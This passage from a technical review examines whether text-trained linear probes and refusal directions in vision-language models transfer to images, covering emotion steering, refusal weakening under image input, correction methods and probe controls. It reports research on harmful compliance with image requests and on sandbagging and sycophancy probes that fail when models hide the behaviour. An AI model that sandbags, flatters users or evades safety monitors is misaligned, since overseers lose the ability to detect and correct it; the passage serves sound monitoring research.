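The problem seems to come from the face images. In AffectNet, the vector for disgust is close to the one for anger, and fear is close to surprise. In RAF-DB, disgust is closer to happiness and fear is closer to anger in all three models. When Xing and colleagues ranked RAF-DB test images by similarity to the disgust vector, only 6% to 16% of the top 50 showed disgust, and most of the others showed happy or neutral faces. RAF-DB also matched the other image collections less well than they matched one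 another. Its left-out cosines were 0.27 to 0.43, though all the comparisons passed the threshold.

RAF-DB vectors still contain usable information about emotion. Probes derived from them classified AffectNet faces with 38% to 42% accuracy, compared with roughly 46% to 52% for probes derived from AffectNet vectors. The weak match with text therefore reflects a change in how a few emotions relate to one another. A rotation can't repair this because it preserves every angle between the vectors.

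### Steering images with vectors from text

Xing and colleagues also tested whether a text vector can change how a model interprets a face. They showed each model faces it had already classified correctly, added an emotion vector at every image token, and asked how the person felt. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation at the layer where it was added. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the added emotion. The text vectors come from stories written by Qwen3-VL, and the researchers did not align them with images.

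| Model | AffectNet faces, text vector | AffectNet faces, image vector | RAF-DB faces, text vector | RAF-DB faces, image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.77 | +4.96 | +6.07 | +5.34 |
| InternVL3.5 | +1.88 | +2.19 | +2.40 | +1.88 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.20 | +1.29 | +1.33 | +1.25 |

An increase of 4.77 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 118. Adding the text vectors also lowered the log-probabilities of the other five emotions on average, and subtracting the vectors reversed both effects. Random vectors of the same length changed the log-probabilities by at most 0.31 and did not favour the added emotion.

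In Qwen3-VL, text and AffectNet vectors for the same emotion have a cosine similarity of only 0.25. If the text vector worked only through the part it shares with the image vector, it should have about the same effect as an image vector at a quarter of the strength. An image vector at a fifth of the strength produced an increase of 1.66, so a quarter should give about 1.9. The text vector produced an increase of 4.77. Unless the model responds very unevenly to different strengths, the rest of the text vector must contribute too.

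The later layers evidently respond to the text direction for an emotion even at image positions, but photographs may not normally produce activations along that direction. Adding a vector can push an activation somewhere that no photograph would, whereas a text probe applied to images can only use differences that photographs produce. So even if steering succeeds, a safety monitor trained on text may not be able to detect the same concept in a picture.

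### What the cosines would mean for a probe

The cosine rule gives an idea of how a classifier trained on stories might perform on images, which Xing and colleagues did not test. The table below illustrates this for a native probe with an AUROC of 0.98 and a weaker one with 0.85, assuming that activations vary equally in every direction.

| Vectors | Cosine | AUROC, native 0.98 | AUROC, native 0.85 |
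|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image, no rotation | 0.15 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| After rotation, left-out emotion, AffectNet and synthetic images | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| After rotation, left-out emotion, RAF-DB | 0.08 to 0.21 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

Without a rotation, a text probe for emotion would do better than chance on photographs but much worse than a native probe. A researcher could mistake this partial transfer for complete failure if the test set were small and the native score modest. The 0.85 column may be more realistic for several emotions, since the AffectNet vectors in Qwen3-VL recognised 93% of happy faces but only 34% of surprised ones.

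Real scores could differ a lot from these, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Removing the neutral directions makes the variation more even, but not completely. The emotion vectors also come from class averages, so they are not the best possible probes.

Both studies suggest that much of what a text probe misses in images is hidden from the probe, not destroyed. Wang and colleagues found some transfer in every direction, but their design can't distinguish a shifted boundary from a turned direction. Xing and colleagues found that the angles between text and image vectors were still large after they removed the offset, yet vectors from images could still be used to recognise emotions in faces. For these concepts, a text probe's poor score on images would be weak evidence that the model had lost the emotion or never encoded it.

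### What six points leave open

A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, and five centred vectors fix only about 0.2% of them. A good score for the sixth emotion is evidence about the few dimensions in which these emotions differ, but it gives no reason to expect that the same rotation would move a text probe for dogs, or for harmful requests, into the right position for images.

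The six emotions are also closely related. In every set of vectors, a single direction accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation, and it usually followed human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). A rotation that aligned only valence would place a left-out fear vector nearer to anger than to happiness. Some of the success could therefore come from valence alone, the dimension that transferred best in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the test within the unpleasant emotions would show whether text and images share finer distinctions, but Xing and colleagues include only four (anger, disgust, fear and sadness), so leaving one out would provide only three for fitting the rotation.

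Averages also don't show how much individual examples vary. A rotation could map the average text vector for fear exactly onto the average image vector for fear even if images of fear and surprise overlapped so much that no linear probe could tell them apart. The fit also uses labelled images of five emotions. Those labels could be used to train native probes for the same five, so the rotation would be useful mainly for emotions without labelled images.

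A stronger test would fit the map to many pairs unrelated to emotion. Xing and colleagues did this between models by running 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs through Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL and fitting a rotation to the paired activations, without using emotion vectors or labels. The cosine between the two models' AffectNet vectors rose from zero to 0.47, and it reached 0.70 with 3,000 neutral faces. With only 100 pairs, it was 0.14 for photographs and 0.38 for faces.

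The same two rotations raised the cosine between the models' text-derived vectors to only 0.29 and 0.21. The rotations were learned from images and aligned the text directions less well, as one would expect if text and images use partly different dimensions. Connecting text with images inside one model would require paired examples, such as photographs with their captions. These pairs would match less exactly than one photograph processed by two models, because captions describe only part of a photograph.

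## A shared direction with less separation: refusal under image input

In the emotion studies, vectors from text and images pointed in quite different directions. For refusal, a model's tendency to decline a request, the direction that separates refused from answered requests seems to be much the same in text and images. But when the request arrives as an image, the two groups lie closer together along that direction (compression). This work goes back to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), which found that adding even a blank image to a request shifts a model's activations away from those for text alone and weakens its refusals.

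### The refusal direction

To find the direction, researchers run text requests through a model, note which ones it refuses, and subtract one average activation from the other:

r = μ_refused − μ_answered

The refusal direction r is a difference-of-means probe with refusal as the label. The activations h come from the last position of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply, and an input's refusal score is h·r. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusal in language models.

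The meaning of r depends on the requests used to compute it. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, subtracted the average for harmless instructions that a model answered from the average for harmful ones that it refused, so their two groups differ in both harmfulness and the model's response. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, used 520 harmful requests and compared those the model refused with those it answered, so their direction reflects how the model responded to a harmful request. Models with safety training refuse most such requests, so the average for the answered ones may come from few examples.

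### Drift and separability

Guo and colleagues studied three models that accept text, images, audio and video: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. They took 472 harmful requests from a benchmark called Omni-SafetyBench, which contains each request as text and in several other formats. The average displacement from text to the other formats is

g_raw = average of [h(other format) − h(text)]

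They then removed the part of this displacement that lies along r:

g = g_raw − (g_raw·r / |r|²) r

The result, which they call modality-induced drift, is orthogonal to the refusal direction r. Their analysis of drift therefore leaves out the offset along r, which they removed.

Each input now has a refusal score, h·r, and a drift score, h·g. To measure how well refused and answered requests separate at a given amount of drift, Guo and colleagues take all harmful inputs whose drift scores fall within a narrow window W. For input i, let a_i be the average distance between its refusal score and those of the other inputs in its own group, and b_i the average distance to the scores in the other group. Then

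s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

and conditional refusal separability, CRS(W), is the average of s_i over the window. Statisticians call this average the silhouette coefficient. It is near 1 when the groups are far apart, near 0 when they overlap heavily, and negative when inputs tend to lie closer to the other group than to their own.

Suppose three refused requests score 4, 5 and 6, and three answered ones score 0, 1 and 2. CRS is then 0.65. If the answered requests move up to 3, 4 and 5, CRS drops to −0.10, but AUROC is still 0.78, so a CRS near zero doesn't mean the scores rank requests at chance. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same factor, leaves CRS unchanged, so a drop in CRS can't come from a constant offset or a uniform shrinking of the activations.

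In all three models, CRS fell and harmful compliance (answering a harmful request) rose as drift increased. In MiniCPM-o, requests given only as images drifted furthest. The trend alone doesn't establish that drift is the cause. Inputs in the same format have similar drift scores, so differences in drift are largely differences in format, and the formats also differ in how hard the request is to make out.

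CRS measures separation only along the text direction, so it could also drop if the refusal direction rotated between formats. To check this, Guo and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each format. The directions were very similar in the late layers, and most similar in the last, which favours compression over rotation. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) similarly identifies a shrinking refusal vector as the main cause of lost safety in models of this type. However, a shorter vector reduces separation only if the spread doesn't shrink with it.

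The similarity in the last layer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the directions could converge there even if the model detected harmful text and harmful images in different ways. The final activation at the last position of the prompt determines the first word of the reply, and refusals tend to open with the same few phrases whatever the format of the request.

### Subtracting the drift

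Guo and colleagues then tested whether drift causes the failure. At each layer they replaced the prompt's activations with

h′ = h − λg

where λ sets the strength. Because g is at right angles to r, h′·r equals h·r. The subtraction by itself leaves every refusal score at that layer unchanged, and CRS with it. Yet harmful compliance generally fell as λ increased, and refused and answered requests separated better in later layers. Large values of λ also damaged performance on ordinary tasks.

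To see where the improvement came from, they applied a weak correction (λ = 0.1) to the earlier layers and measured how much the refusal score rose at a later one:

S(x) = (h_corrected·r − h_original·r) / |r|

In the middle and late layers, S was much larger for harmful inputs than for benign ones. It was also larger for harmful requests that the model had originally answered than for those it had refused.

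This result suggests that the information was hidden rather than destroyed. Subtracting a fixed vector is invertible and adds no information about any particular request. If the later layers then push harmful inputs further towards refusal than benign ones, the activations must already have contained something that distinguishes the two. The later layers are nonlinear, and they recover what the text direction missed. That information need not have been at the last position, because the subtraction covers the whole prompt and later layers can draw on the image tokens.

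Because g is at right angles to r only within a single layer, the correction can change refusal scores directly when the residual stream carries it to later layers with a different r. But this direct effect is the same for every input, so it can't explain why refusal scores rose more for harmful inputs.

The choice of benign inputs is a more serious weakness. They came from a different dataset, OmniInstruct, which Guo and colleagues converted to the same formats. A threshold on S separated the harmful and benign sets with 91.6% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model and format, so some difference between them survived. Harm is the obvious candidate, but the sets also differ in subject and phrasing. A stronger test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, as Tsatsos did in the prompts for his probes.

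### Outcomes of the adaptive method

A fixed λ sets the same correction for every input, so Guo and colleagues built an adaptive method, ReGap. It first applies the weak correction and measures S, then applies a stronger correction if S exceeds a threshold and a weaker one otherwise. They compared ReGap with ShiftDC, an earlier method that removes the displacement along r, and with adding r to the activations. The table gives harmful compliance in percent. For Omni-SafetyBench, this is the share of harmful requests the model answered, among those it understood. For MM-SafetyBench, which pairs images with text, it is the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

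| Model | Test | Unchanged | ReGap | ShiftDC | Adding r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Omni-SafetyBench, images | 82.1 | 17.1 | 53.0 | 3.5 |
| MiniCPM-o | Omni-SafetyBench, images | 86.4 | 30.6 | 70.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Omni-SafetyBench, images | 83.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MM-SafetyBench | 76.8 | 14.2 | 46.3 | 1.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | MM-SafetyBench | 69.8 | 65.4 | 57.6 | 23.6 |
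| Qwen3-Omni | MM-SafetyBench | 58.1 | 36.3 | 26.9 | 21.0 |

On image inputs, ReGap reduced harmful compliance from 82.1% to 17.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni, but only from 83.8% to 48.5% in Qwen3-Omni. Adding r usually reduced compliance further, but it greatly worsened general performance. On OmniBench, a test of ordinary questions about images and sounds, MiniCPM-o's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 30.4% when the researchers added r, but was 49.2% with ReGap.

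With the correction, MiniCPM-o's compliance on MM-SafetyBench fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%, or by about 28 of 644 requests. Guo and colleagues had estimated the drift and the thresholds on Omni-SafetyBench alone, so the correction may not have suited these images. Adding r lowered compliance to 23.6%, so the model could still refuse such requests. But adding r pushes every input towards refusal, so this drop doesn't show whether the model's activations distinguished these requests from harmless ones.

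ShiftDC, which corrects the offset along r that the drift direction leaves out, did better than ReGap on MM-SafetyBench in both MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-Omni. Lost separation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the missing refusals.

One result is inconsistent with the published settings. For MiniCPM-o's combined audio and text inputs, Guo and colleagues list the stronger correction as zero, which would leave about 99% of the harmful requests unchanged. Yet harmful compliance on these inputs fell from 35.2% to 16.6%.

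### Refused and harmful are different labels

CRS compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. It includes no harmless requests, so it can't measure how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

Low CRS is poor evidence that a model has lost the concept of harm. For example, a model could have one coordinate for harm and another for refusal. Every harmful request scores 5 on the harm coordinate and every harmless one scores 0, while the refusal coordinate varies with wording and format. If refused and answered requests overlap on the refusal coordinate, CRS will be near zero and the model will answer some harmful requests, but a probe for harm will still make no errors.

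A low CRS isn't evidence that the model has lost its decision either. Guo and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next word, so at any layer the activations across the whole prompt determine the first word of the reply. Those activations must therefore still contain information about whether the reply will open with a refusal. When CRS is low, the refusal direction at the last position doesn't capture that information well.

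Other research also separates harm from refusal. D'Incà and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two in separate subspaces of language models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) constructs a refusal direction from questions the image doesn't answer, where the model sometimes declines to guess. These questions are all harmless, so a refusal probe trained on them would be unrelated to harm.

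### Recentred text directions for images and video

D'Incà and colleagues come closer to testing for harm, because they label images by content and not by the model's response. They asked models to caption safe and unsafe images and measured how well the text refusal direction told the two apart:

Sep = average cos(h, r) for unsafe images − average cos(h, r) for safe images

Sep was low in the three models D'Incà and colleagues examined. In Gemma 3, the activations for safe and unsafe images both pointed strongly towards refusal. The researchers then recentred the activations by subtracting the average activation for images filled with random colours, which required no unsafe images. Sep rose in all three models, and they conclude that recentring recovers safety information that a visual component had obscured.

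The rise in Sep can't establish that, because recentring shifts every score h·r by the same amount. The text direction therefore separates the two classes as well as it did before, and AUROC is unchanged. Only the cosines change, because the vectors become shorter. For example, suppose r lies along the first of three coordinates, unsafe images have the activation (3, 4, 100), and safe ones have (−3, 4, 100). Sep is about 0.06. Subtracting the shared component (0, 0, 100) raises it to 1.2, but the scores differ by 6 both before and after.

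Recentring does move the zero point, which matters for the paper's steering method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). MARS adds the refusal direction only to inputs whose recentred score is positive, so with a badly placed zero it can push nearly every input towards refusal. The table gives refusal rates in percent, with safe images first and unsafe images second.

| Model | No steering | Steering without recentring | MARS |
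|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

The effect of the offset is clearest in Molmo2. Without recentring, it refused almost all requests to caption an image. With recentring, it refused for 68.1% of the unsafe images and 7.3% of the safe ones. In Qwen3-VL, steering was already selective without recentring. In every model, a direction from text helped to distinguish unsafe from safe images, so some information about harm survived in a form close to the one the model uses for text. The refusal rates also depend on how strongly MARS steers and how each model responds, so they can't be read as probe scores.

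Though fitted without video data, MARS also raised the refusal rate for requests paired with unsafe videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. This video benchmark contains no safe videos, so it can't measure how selective the steering was. MARS mostly preserved performance on ordinary image questions, except in Qwen3.5, where accuracy on one benchmark fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

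### One direction or several

The evidence favours a shared mechanism for producing refusals, but leaves open whether models detect harm in text and images along the same directions. The best evidence on both points comes from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. To find individual units whose activity causes refusal, the researchers selected candidates with a linear probe, then set each one to its average value on safe inputs and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse.

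They found 48 to 130 such units per model using text, and 0 to 9 using images, which they always paired with the same neutral question. Disabling the text units reduced refusals of harmful images by about 20 percentage points on average, with reductions in nine of the ten models. Disabling the image units had no consistent effect. Refusals of harmful images therefore depend heavily on units found using text alone.

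Some of these units may control only the wording of a refusal. In Qwen3.5-9B, disabling the text units made stock refusal phrases much rarer, but the refusal rate, as scored by a judge model on the full replies, fell far less. In other models, the two measures fell by similar amounts.

Li and colleagues also looked for whole directions that separate harmful from safe inputs. They removed the best k directions from the activations at one layer and measured the drop in refusal rate, in percentage points. They report that the effect levels off at five directions for text but keeps growing up to fifty for images, and conclude that safety information about images is spread over many more dimensions. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL alongside the effect of removing k random directions.

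| Directions removed | Text, best directions | Text, random | Images, best directions | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

For text, the drop in refusals levels off at only 5 points, compared with 1 point for random directions. If five directions held most of what the model needs to refuse harmful text, removing them should have had a much larger effect. The result suggests that, in this model, the method failed to capture most of the text mechanism or other layers could compensate. The five-direction claim fits GLM-4.1V better, where removing five text directions reduced refusals by 48 points and removing fifty reduced them by 52.

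In Qwen2.5-VL, a single direction accounts for a 30-point drop for images, 25 points more than a random direction. With fifty directions, the drop is 28 points larger than with fifty random ones, so most of the apparent growth from adding directions also occurs with random directions. In three other models, the drop for images grew from 4–13 points with five directions to 19–42 points with fifty. Those figures agree better with many separate directions for harm in images, but Li and colleagues report the comparison with random directions only for Qwen2.5-VL.

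## What the probe may have learned from text instead of the concept

A text probe can fail on images because of the sentences used to train it, not only because the model's image activations are offset, rotated or compressed relative to its text activations. If a certain word, style, sentence length or topic tends to accompany the label, the probe can score well on text by detecting that cue instead of the concept. Photographs lack the cue, so the probe fails on them even if their activations represent the concept.

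### A danger probe that reads the word "danger"

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for danger, using sentences such as "There is danger on the road ahead" as positive examples and ordinary sentences without the word as negative ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only two coordinates of the activations matter. The first tracks whether the word "danger" appears and separates the classes by 6 standard deviations. The second tracks whether the situation is dangerous and separates them by 3. If the coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best direction is w = (2, 1).

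The AUROC on held-out sentences is almost exactly 1, because the dangerous ones contain the word too. Safe sentences score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2 × 6 + 3 = 15, so the threshold is 7.5.

Suppose the danger coordinate works for photographs exactly as it does for text, but the word coordinate still averages 0. Dangerous photographs then have an average score of 3, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The probe's AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.98 for a native probe, and the text threshold misses about 98% of the dangerous photographs. A probe that relied on the word alone would have an AUROC of 0.50.

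The model in this example represents danger identically in text and images, yet the angle between the probe trained on text and the probe trained on images is 63°. A researcher who measured only that angle would wrongly conclude that the model represents danger along different directions in text and images.

The same errors occur in text. "The bridge is about to collapse" describes danger without using the word, so the probe misses such sentences as often as it misses dangerous photographs. It also flags about 98% of harmless sentences like "There is no danger here". A researcher could therefore find the fault without using images.

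### Phrasing and trigger words in probes for harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this kind of fault in probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on held-out prompts from their training datasets. But vocabulary alone was nearly enough to tell the datasets apart, since a naive Bayes classifier using only the words and short phrases in each prompt scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

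The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so their earlier errors must have come largely from phrasing. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe but alarmingly worded prompts in XSTest, the paired set that Tsatsos used.

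The probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar datasets. Those test sets contain no harmless prompts, so the figures depend on the threshold and don't measure how well the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. When asked directly, three of the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly in every dataset tested, so they could evidently identify harmful prompts that the probes missed.

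Wang, Wei and colleagues go too far in calling the fault inherent to probing, because they report no probe trained with the harmless rewrites among its negative examples. Tsatsos trained probes on matched harmful and harmless requests, and they performed well on types of prompt that were not in their training data.

### Emotion with and without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested whether emotion probes depend on emotion words. One set of texts contained 80 crowdsourced descriptions with explicit emotion vocabulary, ten for each of eight emotions. The other contained 96 vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words or descriptions of inner states. One vignette conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Each emotion appeared in three topics, so a probe could not identify grief just by detecting bereavement.

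Keeman trained eight-way linear probes on each set in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, then tested them on the other set. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Keyword texts, native | Vignettes, native | Keyword probe on vignettes | Vignette probe on keyword texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
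| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

The native scores on vignettes show that the models encode emotions without needing the words. In every model, transfer was better from vignettes to keyword texts than in the reverse direction, by 0.11 to 0.12 in the smallest models and by 0.015 to 0.035 in the others. Keeman attributes this to probes trained on keyword texts relying partly on words that the vignettes lack. A probe trained on vignettes has to use the situation, and keyword texts describe situations too. The danger example follows the same pattern. A probe trained on sentences without the word would have an AUROC of 0.98 on sentences with it, compared with 0.83 for the reverse transfer.

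Asymmetry can also arise without keywords. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated brain scans in which two datasets shared an underlying pattern but differed in noise. Classifiers transferred better from the noisy dataset to the clean one, by more than 10 percentage points when the noise levels differed greatly. In a second simulation with equal noise, the informative measurements in one dataset were a subset of those in the other, and classifiers transferred better from the smaller set to the larger. The keyword explanation resembles this second case, since keyword texts contain both situations and keywords. But the vignettes are also harder to classify, so a difference in noise would predict the same asymmetry that Keeman found.

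Comparing each transferred probe with a native one removes the effect of an easier test set. This eliminates most of the asymmetry in the four larger models, where the keyword probe scored 0.046 to 0.066 below the native probe on vignettes and the vignette probe scored 0.042 to 0.053 below the native probe on keyword texts. In the two smallest models, the two shortfalls still differ by about 0.05 to 0.06, but AUROC differences shrink near the maximum of 1, where the native keyword scores lie.

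The Gaussian model avoids that problem by comparing separations, d', instead of AUROCs. If texts from sets A and B have class differences Δ_A and Δ_B and the same covariance Σ, the best probe for A keeps this share of the native separation on B:

Δ_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_B / √(Δ_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_A · Δ_Bᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_B)

Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged. In the danger example, the probe keeps 45% of the native separation in both directions, even though the AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.98. When Keeman's scores are converted to separations, keyword probes keep 58% to 69% on vignettes and vignette probes keep at most 54% on keyword texts, which reverses the asymmetry. The conversion is rough because each score averages eight emotions and the native keyword scores are close to 1.

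The asymmetry is only weak evidence that the probe relies on keywords, because the two sets also differ in author, style and topic control. In four of the six models, the activations clustered more by set than by emotion. Deleting only the emotion words from the same texts would isolate their effect.

The same caution applies when results differ between text and images, as with CLIP on ImageNet phrases and the emotion probes that transferred best to text.

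### When the text states the behaviour

Probes for a model's behaviour can rely on text about that behaviour. A system prompt may tell a model to underperform on a test, or the model may write in its reasoning that it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that filtering out such text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting, in tests of sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias.

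The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. Probes for bias scored 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in unfiltered tests, and probes for sandbagging scored 0.51, compared with 0.89.

A probe trained on cases where the text doesn't mention sandbagging might still find a representation of it. Filtering out the mentions may also remove more than a superficial cue, since an instruction to underperform can cause the behaviour, and the model may represent sandbagging most clearly in the activations at those tokens.

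This kind of cue can also make transfer to images look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests a sandbagging probe on questions about photographs but keeps the same written instruction to underperform. The probe can then score well by responding to the instruction, even if it can detect nothing in the activations for the photographs.

### General and domain-specific directions for truth

A probe may also learn a mixture of a broad concept and something specific to its training data. Ying and colleagues studied this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using true and false statements of five types:

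- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (for example, if a = b and b = c, then a = c)
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types had an AUROC above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

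A probe trained on all the datasets together also detected the sycophantic lies, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain can combine the two kinds. To separate them, the researchers applied iterative nullspace projection to all domains together, which gave several general directions. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing these general directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and performed near chance in the others.

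Some of the domain-specific directions may reflect wording more than truth. A language model produced the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so a probe could partly learn to detect negation. The researchers varied the alterations to limit this but acknowledge that misleading cues may remain. Steering gives some evidence that the directions are more than dataset artefacts, though the effects are small. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

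The probes' training text can't explain every failure in the study. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes were trained on the same statements in both versions, so the difference suggests that the models' later training changed how they represent these lies.

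### What partial transfer can mean

A text probe that mixes a direction shared with images and a direction specific to text will transfer partly, as the danger probe did with an AUROC of 0.83 on photographs. The score would be the same if the concept's direction had rotated by 63° between text and images. Partial transfer therefore doesn't mean that the model represents the concept only weakly in images.

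A danger probe may fail on photographs because it learned the word "danger" instead of the concept, or because the model represents the concept along a different direction for images. Retraining the probe on sentences where the word no longer predicts the label can distinguish these cases. In the first case, its AUROC on photographs should rise to 0.98. In the second, retraining won't help.

Training one probe on text and images together would be less informative than testing a text-trained probe on images, because the joint probe can succeed even when the two modalities share no direction. Suppose text separates the classes by 3 standard deviations along one coordinate, and images separate them by 3 along another. A probe with equal weights on both coordinates has an AUROC of 0.93 in each modality. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their general truth directions are sums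 of domain-specific ones.

### Controls for the training text

Five controls can narrow down the cause of a failed transfer. The table assumes that the researcher also trains native probes.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a second text dataset | Any change of dataset would cause as large a loss | Cues that both text datasets contain; an unusually large difference between the text and image examples |
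| Use captions and photographs of the same scenes | Text and images cover different subjects, or the concept is more common in one | Cues in the captions' wording; visual details that captions omit; offset, rotation and compression |
| Render the training text as images | Text and images differ in content or wording | The model reads the pictures poorly; offset, rotation and compression |
| Vary the training text | The probe relies on a cue found in only some kinds of text | Cues common to all the training text; offset, rotation and compression |
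| Measure transfer in both directions | One modality is easier to classify | Rotation and text-only cues, which can both reduce transfer in either direction |

The second text dataset is most useful if it lacks the suspected cue, as Keeman's vignettes do. If both datasets describe danger with the word "danger", a probe that detects only the word will transfer perfectly between them and then fail on photographs, and the researcher would wrongly blame the change from text to images. Wang and colleagues used two text datasets to estimate domain shift in their emotion study, but shared vocabulary could have made that estimate too low.

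Matching captions to photographs matters because the choice of examples can have a large effect. Xing and colleagues found that changing the source of their stories or images altered the arrangement of emotions more than changing the model did. But ordinary captions usually name what is in the photograph, so a dog probe trained on them can still rely on the word "dog". Captions that describe a dog without naming it would remove that cue while keeping the scenes matched.

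Rendering a sentence as an image keeps its words the same and changes only how the model receives them. If a probe works on typed sentences but fails on images of them, the cause can't be content missing from the images. A probe that works on both may still be relying on keywords, because the images contain the same words.

In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues rendered film-review sentences as images in different fonts, trained a linear sentiment probe on CLIP's image embeddings of one font, and tested it on the others. In one model, a probe trained on Roboto had an F1 score of 0.78 on Roboto and 0.77 on Times New Roman, but only 0.57 on the script font Dancing Script. The experiment measures transfer between fonts, not from text to images, because the probes used only image embeddings.

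As a control, the researchers replaced each letter with the one nine places later in the alphabet. Probes trained and tested on the encrypted sentences scored 0.61, so consistent letter patterns alone can't explain the 0.78. But the test doesn't rule out that the probes relied on keywords. CLIP may recognise "awful" but not its encrypted form, and a probe could then classify the original reviews by detecting such words.

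Varying the training text can also fix this problem. In the danger example, the researcher could add dangerous sentences without the word and safe sentences with it until the word was equally common in both classes. Both classes would then have the same average along the word coordinate, and the best probe would give that coordinate no weight. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Those datasets were still all text, so a probe could rely on a cue that is common in sentences but absent from photographs.

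## Testing whether the information survives

If the dog probe fails on photographs even after a researcher has ruled out keywords and other cues in the training text, the activations may still contain the concept in another form. Seven tests help determine whether they do. The easiest to run come first because they catch mistakes that would make the later results hard to interpret.

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
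|---|---|---|
| Check that the photographs show the concept | The labels describe something a model could encode | The researcher needs better photographs or labels |
| Recentre the activations and use AUROC | The probe ranks photographs well, and only its threshold was wrong | The probe's direction may be wrong, or the concept may be absent |
| Align images with text, using pairs that exclude the concept | The concept is present, and its direction changed in step with others | The pairs may not determine the concept's direction |
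| Train a native linear probe | The concept is present and linearly readable | It may be nonlinear, elsewhere in the model or absent, or the training set may be too small |
| Train a nonlinear probe | The concept is present in a form that linear probes miss | Another reader, or more data, might still find it |
| Probe earlier layers and other tokens | The model encoded the concept, and the researcher knows where | The model may never have encoded it |
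| Retrain the model briefly | The model can quickly regain the concept | The concept may be gone, or the retraining may have been too brief |

### Checks before training a new probe

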